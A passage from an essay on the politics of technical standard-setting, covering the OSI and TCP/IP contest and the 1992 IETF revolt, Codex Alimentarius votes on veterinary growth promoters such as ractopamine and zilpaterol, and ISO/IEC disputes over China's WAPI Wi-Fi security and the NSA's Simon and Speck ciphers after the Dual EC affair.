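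Governments backed OSI anyway. In 1988 the US Department of Commerce ordered federal agencies to start buying computers that followed OSI in August 1990. In Europe, IBM had offered universities a network based on its own protocols, and the Commission and academic networks responded with a joint programme to move to OSI. In January 1990 RARE, the association running that programme, accepted TCP/IP because it offered researchers services that OSI still lacked, but kept OSI as its long-term goal.

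### What running code proved

After the CCITT's rejection, Cerf left the international group and joined Bob Kahn at ARPA, the US defence research agency, where they developed TCP/IP with a small community of ARPA contractors. IP carries the datagrams, while TCP runs on the computers at either end and resends any that are lost. Its supporters' best argument was that it worked, which anyone could check by running the software.

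This claim was stronger than claims of reliability or openness because outsiders could check it. Levilion told Russell that a company's head of computing had to choose between OSI, which was more complete and elaborate but expensive, and TCP/IP, which was free and "you just have to load it". Equipment makers had to buy paper copies of the OSI standards from ISO even to read them.

The code was free partly because the US government had paid for it. ARPA funded the University of California's work to build TCP/IP into Unix, an operating system popular with universities. On 1 January 1983, ARPA also stopped supporting the ARPANET's older protocol, so its contractors had to switch to TCP/IP to stay connected. Government orders also favored OSI, but they required agencies to buy a system that was still unfinished. Opponents could fairly point to TCP/IP's military origins. The University of Washington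 lecture slide *Why the Internet will Fail* lists objections from around 1992, including that TCP/IP was a proprietary Department of Defense protocol and that the internet's standards process was "not open".

TCP/IP's spread proved that datagrams could serve a worldwide network, which the CCITT had thought too risky, but it is weaker evidence that they were the better design. In *OSI*, a message to an internet history mailing list, Chiappa (2013) stresses the head start TCP/IP had, because a network is more useful to each user when more people are on it, so the larger one tends to keep growing. Després maintains that email and the web would have run just as well on virtual circuits, and says that Cerf later agreed. Després also argues that the internet works without guarantees because it has so much spare capacity that its queues seldom overflow. Few carriers could have afforded that much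 capacity in 1976, when lines were expensive.

### The revolt of 1992

By 1992 the internet was running short of addresses. An IP address had 32 bits, enough in theory for about 4.3 billion machines, but the way addresses were assigned used them up much faster. Després had seen the same difficulty in the 1970s, when he noted that short addresses run out, though long ones waste capacity. The routing information that the main networks had to store was also doubling about every year.

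OSI's datagram option, CLNP, had addresses of up to 160 bits. In *TCP and UDP with Bigger Addresses (TUBA)*, Callon (1992) proposed replacing IP with CLNP and leaving TCP and the applications unchanged. In June the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a group of senior engineers who oversaw the IETF's standards, met in Kobe, Japan, and endorsed CLNP as the basis for a new version of IP.

Chapin (1992), the board's chair, announced the decision in *IAB's proposals in response to the work of the ROAD group*. Chapin called CLNP, together with a more efficient way of assigning addresses and grouping routes, "the best technical solutions" and insisted that the plan did not mean "adopting OSI". The IETF normally let rival proposals compete until one proved itself, but Chapin argued that there was no time for this because the internet might first "drown in its own explosive success".

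Partridge (1992) replied the next day in *IPv7 (CLNP) a mistake*, raising the issue of control first. If the internet shared a protocol with OSI, any future change would need ISO's approval, and ISO had very different ideas about testing standards before adopting them and about charging for copies. Partridge then turned to the technical faults. For example, CLNP could not yet send one packet to many receivers at once, whereas IP already did so in commercial products.

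The IETF's preference for running code did not settle the matter, because CLNP also had running code. Callon noted that vendors sold it and networks were already deploying it. A later IETF specification, *Use of ISO CLNP in TUBA Environments*, describes CLNP's service as "essentially the same" as IP's.

Two weeks after the announcement, the IETF met in Cambridge, Massachusetts. David Clark of MIT, a veteran of the internet's design, showed a slide that became the organisation's motto: "We reject: kings, presidents and voting. We believe in: rough consensus and running code." The meeting put an end to the board's plan. According to Russell, hundreds of engineers howled in protest and then sacked their leaders for heresy, out of prejudice against OSI. Crocker (2013), who helped to manage the IETF's work at the time, calls this a gross mischaracterisation in *OSI*. Crocker thought CLNP had a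 reasonable chance of winning, and blames the revolt on the board's decision to cut the evaluation short. Partridge's message gives some support to both accounts, since Partridge attacks ISO's process at length and ends by asking for at least one alternative to CLNP.

CLNP remained a candidate until 1994. Day later claimed that the rules had excluded it from the start. Carpenter (2013), in *OSI*, disagrees but says that keeping control of the protocol was "a very major issue in some minds". In May 1994, Carpenter drafted a review which found that CLNP missed several important requirements and probably needed changes. That finding deserves more weight than most because Carpenter had entered the process as an advocate of CLNP.

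*Recommendation for IPng* (Bradner and Mankin, 1995) reported faults in all the candidates. An IETF working group then revised its proposal to fix many of them, and the revised proposal became IPv6. If ISO had to agree to every change, as Partridge feared, CLNP's supporters could not have revised theirs so freely. Control over the protocol therefore affected the technical contest as well.

Chapin's warning about time was exaggerated. The internet kept running while the IETF deliberated, partly because the board's own short-term remedy worked. In 2013 IPv6 still carried only about 1% of the world's internet traffic.

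### Politics without votes

In the rest of the talk, *A Cloudy Crystal Ball*, Clark (1992) called OSI yesterday's "standards elephant" and the IETF today's. Clark also compared the way the IETF approved standards to the House of Lords, and listed setting a long-term direction among the things it did badly. Clark's motto is still easy to read as a claim that the IETF had left politics behind. One writer, in a passage preserved by Elon University, was more confident than Clark and took the motto to mean that the organisation did not let caucusing, lobbying or charismatic leaders set its course.

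*The Internet and the Advantages of Autocratic Design, 1970s–1990s* (Russell, 2014) makes the opposite case, that the internet benefited from autocratic design. For most of its early life, TCP/IP did not need the agreement of IBM, the carriers or foreign governments. Its designers answered to one funder, which could order its contractors to adopt the result. OSI's committees had to accommodate every participant, and the options they added to avoid conflict made the standard worse. The internet's engineers had largely avoided such bargaining, but they fought as hard as anyone over a decision that would have given ISO a say.

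The winning side was therefore no less political, but it was organised differently. Its habit of testing software before approving a standard was an advantage because it exposed designs that did not work. But a test cannot show who should be allowed to change a working protocol, a question that returned with China's New IP proposal at the ITU. It also cannot show which uses of a network count as attacks on it, and IETF engineers later had to decide whether mass surveillance was one.

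Partridge at least argued openly about control. Today, a national body that votes against an ISO draft and gives control as its only reason risks not having its vote counted.

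## "Science-based" food standards and the votes on growth promoters

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, whose members are governments, writes international standards for food, from limits on pesticide residues to the labelling of infant formula. Two United Nations agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO), set it up in 1963. ISO's rules give weight to "technical" objections without defining them. Codex members went further and agreed in writing that their standards must rest on science, but they have argued ever since about what else may count. Some of their longest disputes concern drugs that make farm animals grow faster or leaner. Members could not reach consensus on these drugs and had to vote.

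### How Codex standards gained legal weight

The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, usually called the SPS Agreement (for "sanitary and phytosanitary"), came into force on 1 January 1995. Unlike the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade, it names Codex as the body whose food standards count. A government may set a stricter food safety rule than Codex, but it needs a scientific justification and a risk assessment. If its rule conforms to the Codex standard, the WTO presumes that the rule complies with the agreement. Mattilsynet, Norway's food safety authority, states in *Codex Alimentarius Commission (CAC)* (2023) that countries that base their rules on Codex standards meet the requirement for a scientific basis.

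Frode Veggeland and Svein Ole Borgen argued in 2005 that this link to the WTO changed how governments negotiated at Codex, because texts they could once ignore might now be used against them in a trade dispute. In one small example, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's minutes of its July 1995 meeting, France reserved its position on several standards for cereals and pulses because the WTO might use even their optional provisions as a reference.

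At the same meeting members adopted four principles, now in the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Statements of Principle Concerning the Role of Science*. The first is that standards must rest on "sound scientific analysis and evidence". The second is that Codex will also consider, where appropriate, "other legitimate factors" that bear on consumers' health and fair practices in the food trade. The third is that labelling can serve both aims. The fourth is that members that agree on how much health protection people need but disagree about other considerations may decline to accept a standard "without necessarily preventing the decision by Codex".

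Spain, speaking for the European Community, proposed deleting the fourth principle, but the meeting kept it over the Community's opposition. The principle means that a country with an ethical or economic objection can opt out of a standard but should not block it.

Codex later adopted criteria that narrowed the second principle. A factor should count only if members can accept it worldwide, or across a region for a regional standard. Economic concerns need supporting figures, and no factor may affect the scientific basis of the risk analysis. A concern for animal welfare that Europeans hold strongly but other members do not share therefore fails the test for a worldwide standard, even if it is legitimate in Europe.

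### From six volunteers to a legal limit

Codex takes its scientific advice on veterinary drugs from the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA). The committee first estimates an acceptable daily intake, the amount a person can eat every day for a lifetime without appreciable risk. It then recommends maximum residue limits for meat and organs. Its work on ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner, shows how it gets from the acceptable intake to the residue limits.

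Ractopamine acts on some of the same receptors as adrenaline and can speed up the heart. The committee relied on a trial in six healthy volunteers and treated the lowest dose, 67 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, as having no effect. As FAO (2010) explains, the committee divided this figure by a safety factor of 50, which was 10 for differences between people multiplied by 5 for especially sensitive people and the small size of the trial. The result was 1.34, which the committee rounded to 1. A person weighing 60 kg could therefore safely eat 60 micrograms a day.

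To set the residue limits, the committee looked at pigs slaughtered 12 hours after their last medicated feed. The FAO monograph on these residues gives an average of 27.6 micrograms per kilogram of kidney, measured as the salt that farmers add to feed. That equals 24.6 micrograms of the drug itself. The committee added three standard deviations to cover animals with unusually high residues:

24.6 + (3 × 22.1) = 90.9, which became a limit of 90.

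Inspectors measure only the unchanged drug, but tissue also contains products the animal's body has made from it. The committee therefore multiplied the limits by 5 for liver and 6 for kidney before estimating what a heavy meat eater would consume.

| Tissue | Limit (micrograms per kg) | Amount eaten per day | Multiplier | Daily intake (micrograms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle | 10 | 300 g | 1 | 3.0 |
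| Liver | 40 | 100 g | 5 | 20.0 |
| Kidney | 90 | 50 g | 6 | 27.0 |
| Fat | 10 | 50 g | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | | 50.5 |

The total is 84% of the 60 micrograms allowed. Several steps are cautious, since few people eat liver and kidney every day, let alone from animals with such high residues. But the result depends on the safety factor. If the committee had chosen 100 instead of 50, the ceiling would have been about 40 micrograms, and the same total would have exceeded it by a quarter.

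No experiment could show the committee exactly how large the safety factor should be. Consumers International's *The Role of Science and "Other Factors" in Codex Decisions* (1998) makes this point about risk assessment in general. The federation of consumer groups accepted that Codex standards must rest on sound science, but called science "never a sufficient basis" because experts must also judge which risks matter and whom to protect. It added that a committee recommending residue limits has already begun to decide how much protection is appropriate. Sheila Jasanoff had reached a similar view in *The Fifth Branch* (1990), her study of scientists who advise American regulators. She found that these advisers routinely mix technical and policy judgements, and that they gain authority partly by drawing the line between the two, a kind of boundary work that the delegates also do.

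The calculation also covers only the safety of the person eating the meat, not the animal's welfare, whether consumers want such meat, or who gains from selling it. In the United States, the label on ractopamine for pigs must warn that the drug increases the risk of animals becoming unable to walk.

### Two hormone votes in 1995

The 1995 meeting had to decide on limits for five hormones that farmers use to fatten cattle. JECFA had found numerical limits unnecessary for the three natural hormones and had recommended them for the two synthetic ones. The European Community had banned all such use since 1988, and its members wanted to wait for a scientific conference it was organising later that year. The other side wanted to adopt the limits at once. The minutes describe a long debate over whether to base the decision on the available scientific evidence or to consider factors other than health.

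The EU countries moved to postpone the decision and lost by 31 votes to 28, with five abstentions. China voted with the United States against the delay. The United States then asked for a secret ballot, in which the limits passed by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. The European Community's observer complained that secrecy contradicted the commission's own decision to be more transparent.

Members then turned to bovine somatotropin, a hormone that makes cows give more milk. The EU again moved to postpone, and this time it won by 33 votes to 31, with six abstentions. Hungary, Iran, Lebanon and South Korea, which had opposed delay on the cattle hormones, now supported it. The United Kingdom switched the other way and voted with the United States. A handful of countries decided both results. The rule that standards must rest on science, which the meeting had just reaffirmed, cannot explain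 why one set of limits passed and the other did not, because JECFA had cleared the hormones in both cases.

The delay lasted for decades. By 2012 opponents were citing cow health and welfare and the risk of antibiotic resistance, while the United States replied that these issues were outside Codex's mandate. DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015) reports that Codex again failed to adopt the limits after a third expert assessment.

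### Ractopamine and the search for a scientific objection

When a Codex committee considered the ractopamine limits, the European Commission opposed them because EU law prohibited using such drugs for growth promotion. The committee noted that this was not a scientific argument and sent the limits forward for adoption. The Commission then asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to establish whether there were "any scientific grounds for concern". EFSA recounts these events in the background section of its *Safety evaluation of ractopamine* (2009). They are a clear example of a rule leading a party to look for a technical reason after it had already decided to object.

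The reason EFSA found was nevertheless a good one. The trial with six volunteers was a preliminary study designed to choose doses for a larger one, not to find a dose without effects, and the participants knew what they were taking. EFSA examined their individual responses and concluded that even the lowest dose might have had an effect. It also thought that the safety factor didn't adequately protect people at higher risk, and that no larger factor could make up for such weak data. EFSA did agree with JECFA that ractopamine was unlikely to cause cancer in consumers.

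JECFA's secretariat answered in 2011 that EFSA had reviewed only the published evaluation and not the original data. The University of Reading (2011) reproduces this exchange from the official report of that year's meeting. The answer is hard to reconcile with EFSA's opinion, which records that the manufacturer supplied the original studies and which includes new statistical analyses of them.

China had a different scientific objection. Three of its national laboratories fed ractopamine to pigs for 30 days, and FAO summarises the results. In the Wuhan study, the lungs held more of the drug than the liver or kidneys and still contained it nine days after the last dose. Pig lung is a common food in China, but the residue limits are based on a list of foods that doesn't include it. JECFA reviewed the data in 2010 and kept its limits. It estimated intake at about half the safe level and reasoned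 that people who eat lung generally eat it instead of other meat.

That may well be true, but it is a claim about Chinese diets rather than pigs. In its rebuttal of European objections, the American Institute in Taiwan (2012), which represents the United States there, reports JECFA's caveat that lung might need a separate limit if people in China ate a significant amount of it.

Both sides also made arguments unrelated to residues. China pointed out that it and the EU produced and ate about 70% of the world's pork, and that a standard without their support would undermine Codex's credibility. Supporters of the limits warned that rejecting them would weaken JECFA and might hold back food production. The United States stressed that no government would have to permit ractopamine on its own farms. But it had an obvious interest in the result, because a Codex limit makes it easier for exporters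 to challenge import bans, as Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* notes.

In 2011 the United States asked for a roll-call vote on adopting the limits, but a majority preferred not to vote on them that year. In a joint statement, the US trade representative's office and the agriculture department blamed politics, saying that "political considerations should not cloud the decisions" of a food safety authority.

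The vote took place in July 2012, at Ghana's request. According to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012), the EU asked for a secret ballot, and members agreed by 92 votes to 41. They then decided by 68 to 64 to proceed to a vote, and adopted the limits by 69 to 67. WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* confirms the final count and adds that seven members abstained. The two sides had switched positions on secrecy since 1995, when the Americans asked for a secret ballot and the European Community objected.

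The two sides also disagreed about what they had been voting on. The American report describes the opposition as based mainly on "non-scientific issues related to consumer concerns", although it acknowledges that work on a limit for lung was still pending. In *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Standards*, a notice from AASV, an American association of pig veterinarians, the veterinarian Kathy Simmons praised Codex for making decisions based on "facts rather than politics". The European Commission's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012) attributes the EU's opposition to outstanding safety concerns. Each side presented itself as the scientific one. The Europeans had the better argument on the narrow question of whether six volunteers were enough, though they would have opposed the drug even if the trial had been perfect.

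### Zilpaterol, where nearly everyone accepted the science

The dispute over zilpaterol, a related drug for cattle, comes close to testing that last point. In 2012 the EU and others opposed even asking JECFA to assess it, arguing that the work would be wasted because they would block any standard. The United States replied that nobody should judge a substance before its scientific assessment was complete. Members followed the advice of FAO's legal counsel and put zilpaterol on the list for assessment.

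The assessment was cautious. *Zilpaterol hydrochloride*, by Boison, Sanders and colleagues, reports that the experts based the acceptable daily intake on a slight increase in trembling among people who had taken a single dose. They set it at 0.04 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, one twenty-fifth of the figure for ractopamine, and set the limit for muscle at 0.5 micrograms per kilogram.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Zilpaterol* (2019) sets the American limit for muscle at 10 parts per billion, 20 times the Codex limit. American regulators had also set an acceptable daily intake about twice JECFA's. Two expert bodies can thus follow the evidence and reach quite different numbers, both of which their governments call science-based. The United States supported the Codex limits even though some beef that was legal at home would exceed them.

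This time EFSA found little to criticise, and its *Review of proposed MRLs* calls JECFA's approach "comprehensible". EFSA also looked at animal welfare, which JECFA had not. The few available studies pointed to possible increases in deaths, heart rate and aggression among cattle, but EFSA could not clearly attribute these to zilpaterol at the recommended doses.

LexBlog's *Codex adopts outbreak guidelines other standards debated* (2023) reports that the EU, the United Kingdom, Russia, Saudi Arabia and China opposed the limits in 2022, while the United States, Chile, Uruguay and Zimbabwe supported them. Members voted to advance the draft, but not to skip the remaining steps and adopt it at once.

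According to Leprêtre (2024), a food standards specialist, members at the 2023 meeting agreed almost unanimously that JECFA's assessment was sound. Thailand and some others asked only that it cover more of the organs eaten in their countries. The dispute was now openly about whether Codex should set a standard for zilpaterol, a drug that many countries prohibit for reasons unrelated to residues. Supporters of the limits replied that national bans on growth promoters were outside Codex's mandate. Some developing countries that did not allow zilpaterol still wanted the limits because they needed a figure to check imported meat against.

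The United Kingdom, with China's support, proposed a footnote saying that countries should trade such meat only by mutual agreement. This would have put the opponents' main concern into the text without changing the limits. Other members objected that the proposal came too late and would create "second class standards". The chair found no consensus, and the limits passed by 88 votes to 49, with 11 abstentions.

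| Year | Drug | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Five cattle hormones | Postpone | 28 | 31 | 5 |
| 1995 | Five cattle hormones | Adopt | 33 | 29 | 7 |
| 1995 | Bovine somatotropin | Postpone | 33 | 31 | 6 |
| 2012 | Ractopamine | Adopt | 69 | 67 | 7 |
| 2023 | Zilpaterol | Adopt | 88 | 49 | 11 |

Codex can adopt a standard by a simple majority of the votes cast. None of the three sets of limits would have passed under ISO's two-thirds rule, since the highest share of votes, for the zilpaterol limits, was 64%.

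Opponents of ractopamine, who had a scientific objection, lost by two votes, while opponents of zilpaterol, who had largely conceded the science, lost by 39. The comparison is rough because the drugs, years and commercial stakes differ, and China has more reason to worry about pork than about beef. Still, the gap is what one would expect under a rule that favours scientific objections, and it suggests that the Commission was wise to send its lawyers' argument to EFSA.

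### Protectionism or legitimate values?

Defenders of the rule on science think it keeps protectionism out of food standards. If any national preference could justify an import ban, governments could invent worries to protect their farmers, much as Japan's ski makers claimed that Japanese snow was special to keep out foreign skis. Critics think the rule excludes values that democracies are entitled to act on. The growth promoter votes partly support both views, but later events fit neither very well.

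The losing side mostly kept its bans. Three months after the 1995 vote, a British minister told Parliament that Codex limits did not bind member countries and that the European ban also covered imported meat (Hansard (1995)). In October 2012 the Council of the European Union (2012) regretted that Codex had adopted the ractopamine limits by only two votes. It also stressed that the EU still prohibited growth promoters and meat from animals treated with them (Agence Europe, *Council concerned at authorisation for Ractopamine* (2012)). In the zilpaterol debate, the United Arab Emirates said it intended to ban such imports too.

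The United States and Canada challenged the European hormone ban at the WTO. In January 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the ban because no adequate risk assessment supported it. But the judges also held that governments need not copy Codex limits and may choose a higher level of protection, and they overturned an earlier finding that the ban was discriminatory or a disguised restriction on trade. This fits poorly with the protectionism theory, because the best-known use of the science rule was against a measure that the judges did not consider protectionist. The ban also applied to European farmers, who lost a cheap way to fatten their cattle.

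The EU refused to lift the ban, and in 1999 the United States imposed punitive duties on European goods worth about $117 million a year. Ten years later the two sides settled on a quota for hormone-free beef. The EU had upheld its values, but a smaller economy might not have been able to afford to do the same. China conceded more. In its "Phase One" trade agreement with the United States in January 2020, it accepted Codex limits for hormones in imported beef and promised a risk assessment of ractopamine. It did so during a tariff war, so bargaining power probably influenced the concession more than the votes in Rome did.

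David Winickoff and Douglas Bushey's 2010 article on the rise of Codex better explains the rule's influence. It argues that Codex's scientific authority and the WTO's legal authority developed together and strengthened each other. Trade law gave governments a reason to care about Codex's risk assessments, and Codex's formal procedures for risk analysis gave trade lawyers a standard that looked independent of any country. On this view, food standards remained political under the rule on science, which determined which arguments counted and so favoured countries that could pay for toxicologists.

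That is largely right, but JECFA's work is still useful. Without it, the developing countries that wanted a zilpaterol limit would have had to do their own assessment or trust the exporter's. The system is weaker at handling what JECFA leaves out. In 1998 Consumers International asked for a clear policy on "other factors" and suggested labelling so that shoppers could act on preferences that Codex could not consider. In 2023 Codex was still working on guidance for applying its principles, and Leprêtre reports that members paused that work until their chairs had gained more experience. The American pork industry was pleased that the key parts of the procedural manual had stayed the same, and Pork Business' *U.S. Secures Positive Outcomes at Codex Meeting* lists this as an achievement alongside the zilpaterol limits.

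## Encryption standards proposed by China and the United States

European regulators could challenge the ractopamine limits because they had seen the data on the six volunteers. Delegates who judge an encryption standard need similar access, since a design that looks strong may have a weakness that only its makers know about. China in 2005 and the United States in 2014 each asked a joint ISO and IEC committee to approve a security design on its technical merits while withholding information needed to judge it. China did not disclose its cipher (the method for scrambling data with a secret key) until the vote was well under way. The US National Security Agency (NSA) published its ciphers in full but would not properly explain how it had designed them.

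### Two replacements for a broken lock

A Wi-Fi network sends data by radio, so anyone nearby can pick up the signal. Encryption keeps them from reading the traffic, and authentication confirms that the user's device and the network's access point are genuine. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an American-based professional association, writes the Wi-Fi standards. Its original security scheme, WEP, turned out to be badly flawed. China issued a replacement called WAPI as a national standard in May 2003, and the IEEE approved its own replacement, 802.11i, known to consumers as WPA2, in 2004.

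The two designs protected much the same things. In WAPI, a central server authenticates the device and the access point to each other. 802.11i provides a framework in which a company can use its existing authentication system. For encryption, 802.11i relies on AES, a cipher the US government chose in an open competition. The WAPI draft did not require any particular cipher, on the grounds that encryption is subject to "national or regional regulations". For use in China, it referred to SMS4, a cipher the Chinese government had not published.

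China's best argument was for deleting WEP, an old encryption scheme, from the international standard. Its national body said that keeping WEP would compromise security and hurt the prestige of ISO and IEC. The IEEE 802.11 Working Group's *Proposed general comments for NB's on ISO/IEC JTC1 Fast Track ballot* (2006) concedes that WEP was discredited, but objects that deleting it would make more than 200 million existing devices noncompliant, and that many of them could not be upgraded. 802.11i therefore marked WEP as obsolete and offered an interim fix for older equipment.

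Letting each country choose its own cipher can also appear neutral, since many governments regulate encryption. The working group correctly replied that nobody could evaluate the security of a system with an undisclosed cipher, and that manufacturers could not build devices that worked everywhere unless all devices had at least one cipher in common.

### Access to the Chinese market

In late 2003 the Chinese government announced that wireless devices sold in the country would have to support WAPI. A foreign manufacturer could comply only by working with one of 11 Chinese companies, as Ellinger (2006) explained in a presentation at Stanford. Intel and other foreign firms objected strongly to depending on local partners, who might also be competitors. The US government took up their complaint, and in 2004 China postponed the requirement indefinitely.

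China then took WAPI to ISO. ISO's approval would have made the requirement much easier to defend under world trade rules if China revived it.

The other side had commercial interests too. Chaplin, Qi and colleagues (2005) wrote an early set of technical comments on WAPI for the IEEE, and all five authors worked for Wi-Fi companies (Intel, Broadcom, Atheros and Symbol). That doesn't make their comments wrong. *Chinese WAPI protocol?*, a June 2006 message to a cryptography mailing list, compares the documents from both sides. It calls the IEEE's later and much longer analysis "compelling and pretty damning" and notes that experts had given WAPI's cipher little, if any, scrutiny.

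In a discussion recorded in *Minutes of JTC1 ad hoc in Atlanta in Nov 11* (Myles, 2011), IEEE committees expected "limited" technical value from sending their standards to ISO and IEC, but they wanted every country to recognise the standards as international, with the protection that trade treaties give. Some also wanted a promise that ISO and IEC would not alter the texts. Partridge had raised the same worry about control of the internet's protocol in 1992.

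### The ballot of 2006

At a meeting in Sulzbach, Germany, in February 2005, Chinese delegates learned that their submission had been withdrawn from the fast track, the shortened procedure for existing standards. According to InformationWeek, they walked out, disputing who had the authority to seek the withdrawal and accusing ISO of favouring 802.11i. Later that year, the heads of ISO and IEC agreed to put both proposals to parallel fast-track ballots, which ran from 7 October 2005 to 7 March 2006.

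The IEEE working group argued that WAPI was not ready. It had listed more than 50 pages of faults, and the rules allowed only one meeting to resolve them. It also saw no evidence that the text matched a Chinese national standard, which the fast track required. China's national body replied that WAPI was a mature technology and that the recent changes were "minor". The working group said those changes included a negotiation procedure copied from 802.11i.

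Another objection was about jurisdiction. The proposal had gone to SC 6, the telecommunications subcommittee, but the working group maintained that authentication schemes belonged elsewhere, possibly in SC 27, the information security subcommittee. China later consulted SC 27 experts, who said that building authentication into a wireless network was outside their scope. If everyone had accepted both opinions, no committee could have approved that part of WAPI, whatever its quality.

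In January 2006 the working group circulated its objections as a form that national bodies could attach to a "no" vote. The form had "XX" where each country was to enter its code, and every comment carried the labels for "general" and "technical". Because ISO and IEC disregard negative votes without technical grounds, the form let a country with no wireless experts cast a "no" vote that counted. One comment, evidently drafted in a hurry, swaps the reference numbers of the two proposals and so, judging by the numbers alone, recommends rejecting 802.11i.

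The IEEE 802.11 Working Group made the positive case for 802.11i in a covering letter, the *Fast Track Executive Summary Letter* (2006). More than 500 engineers from about 30 countries had contributed to the standard, in a process open to anyone. Outside cryptographers had reviewed it and found no flaws in the design. Over 50 companies made certified products that worked together, and buyers were installing about 275,000 new devices a day. The last two points are evidence of success rather than security, but success matters a great deal for a standard meant to let devices connect.

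China eventually published SMS4 in January 2006. In mid-March, Johnston (2006) confirmed in *Re*, a message to the same mailing list, that it was available in Chinese. National bodies therefore had about two months at most to study it before the ballot closed, and few of their experts knew Chinese.

WAPI received 22% support and 802.11i 86%, InformationWeek reported. In comments attached to their votes, some countries objected to WAPI's closed development process and undisclosed algorithms, and some complained about intense lobbying. New Zealand's national body, which voted for 802.11i, thought parts of WAPI could be valuable additions later.

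The secret cipher was probably only one reason for the result. The two proposals made contradictory changes to the same document, so ISO and IEC could hardly adopt both, and one was already in most new laptops. But the secrecy gave countries with no commercial interest in the matter a good reason to support the proposal already in use.

A Chinese standards group blamed Intel and the IEEE for the defeat of China's proposed wireless security standard. It claimed to have 49 pieces of evidence that the IEEE had misled voters, according to InformationWeek's *China Group Claims 'Conspiracy' Behind WLAN Security-Standard Defeat*. China's formal appeals alleged a conspiracy, insults and intimidation. ISO and IEC dismissed the appeals and published 802.11i in July 2006.

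### When the IEEE asked China for details

China tried again in 2008, proposing WAPI as a separate standard alongside 802.11i. The China National Body's position paper, *The Validity of WAPI IS Option* (2008), claimed that 802.11i had "security loopholes and structural weaknesses" but did not describe any. The IEEE had argued that only its own engineers had the "organizational memory" to revise Wi-Fi standards, and China reasonably replied that an open organisation should have that memory in its public documents.

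The formal proposal of 2009 finally cited some evidence: two research papers on attacks, a third on how malware might spread between home routers, and a magazine article about that third paper. IEEE 802 (2009), the committee above the Wi-Fi working group, reviewed these sources in a letter. They covered WEP, networks with no security at all, and the interim fix for old equipment, which the IEEE was already phasing out. The paper on routers explicitly assumed that the newer security could not be attacked. IEEE 802 concluded that there were no known attacks on the mandatory parts of the standard.

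By November 2011 the two sides were close to an agreement. According to Myles's minutes, the IEEE group would accept a version of the WAPI proposal that dropped its claims against 802.11i, and nobody there was insisting that WAPI should stop. The allegation that Wi-Fi was unsafe had been the main obstacle to agreement, but it was also the main reason for a second standard, and the minutes describe the case for WAPI as "much weaker" without it. China withdrew the project soon afterwards and did not make its reasons public.

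Although ISO rejected WAPI, from 2009 the Chinese government required mobile phones with Wi-Fi sold in China to support WAPI too. Apple and other foreign makers added it, but hardly anyone used it.

The argument over security continued with the roles reversed. In ballots on later IEEE standards, China kept raising security concerns, and the IEEE kept replying that it knew of no defects and would like technical details. In *Invitation to attend IEEE 802 March 2017 Plenary Session*, Nikolich (2017) acknowledged that this had frustrated both sides and invited China to present its concerns in Vancouver. The letter went to a member of China's mirror committee whose email address was at IWNCOMM, the company behind WAPI, and the IEEE's contact for the matter worked for Cisco.

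That October, researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium disclosed a flaw in how 802.11i sets up a connection, which manufacturers corrected with software updates. The IEEE had therefore been wrong if "no known attacks" was taken to mean "no weaknesses". China deserves little credit, because it had alleged loopholes for a decade without identifying this one.

### Ciphers for very small devices

Some radio tags on warehouse pallets have no battery and run on the energy in the reader's signal. They have room for only a small circuit, most of which they need for other tasks. A cipher that runs easily on a laptop can be too large or too slow for such a tag or for a cheap sensor, so cryptographers have designed "lightweight" ciphers that need fewer components and less power.

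The NSA began work on the ciphers Simon and Speck in 2011 and published both in the summer of 2013. Simon is meant for dedicated circuits and Speck for software on small processors. Each comes in ten versions, which differ in key length and in the size of the data block they encrypt at a time. In 2014 the United States proposed adding them to an existing ISO and IEC standard for lightweight ciphers, which SC 27 maintains.

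NSA's *SIMON and SPECK Information Paper* presents the agency's best case for the two ciphers. Simon and Speck came at or near the top of almost every performance comparison, and other designers had explicitly tried to compete with them. Outside cryptographers had analysed their security in more than 70 papers. The agency had also certified the versions with the largest blocks and keys to protect US national security systems. This certification supports the agency's case because hiding a weakness in the ciphers would have meant gambling that no foreign rival would ever find it in American equipment.

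The NSA openly said it wanted ISO approval partly so that the Defense Department could buy secure equipment on the commercial market. Its officials told Reuters that companies were more likely to use the ciphers if ISO had approved them. In *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight* (Menn, 2017), Curtis Dukes, who had recently retired as head of the NSA division responsible for defence, said there were "probably some legitimate questions" about whether anyone needed the ciphers, since similar ones already existed.

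### The Dual EC affair

Many delegates suspected another motive because of a standard that ISO had approved a few years earlier. Encryption depends on random numbers, and anyone who can predict them may be able to work out the keys. NSA experts had designed a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC. Ashur and Luykx point out in *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck* that ISO adopted it in November 2005, before the American standards agency NIST did.

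In 2007 mathematicians in private industry showed that Dual EC could contain a back door, which would let whoever had designed it eavesdrop undetected. They had not proved that it did contain one, and Dual EC remained a standard. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked a large collection of the agency's documents. According to Menn, they describe how the NSA guided Dual EC through four ISO meetings and regarded its approval as a success. Another document was a request for funds to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems". Reuters reported that the US government had paid the security company RSA $10 million to include Dual EC in a product for programmers. ISO and other bodies withdrew their endorsements.

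The NSA had thus used a standards body's reputation for neutral engineering as cover, and it was the same body that it now asked to approve Simon and Speck. Orr Dunkelman, an Israeli delegate and computer scientist, told Menn: "I don't trust the designers." Chris Mitchell, a British delegate, supported the ciphers because nobody had managed to break them, but agreed that trust in US government participants was "non-existent". At a meeting in Jaipur in October 2015, an American delegate who had also worked on the standardisation of Dual EC called it the elephant in the room, said the agency had apologised, and suggested that everyone move on. (Ashur and Luykx, who were taking part as experts, reconstructed this exchange from memory, since the official summary omits it.)

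### Asking for the reasons behind a design

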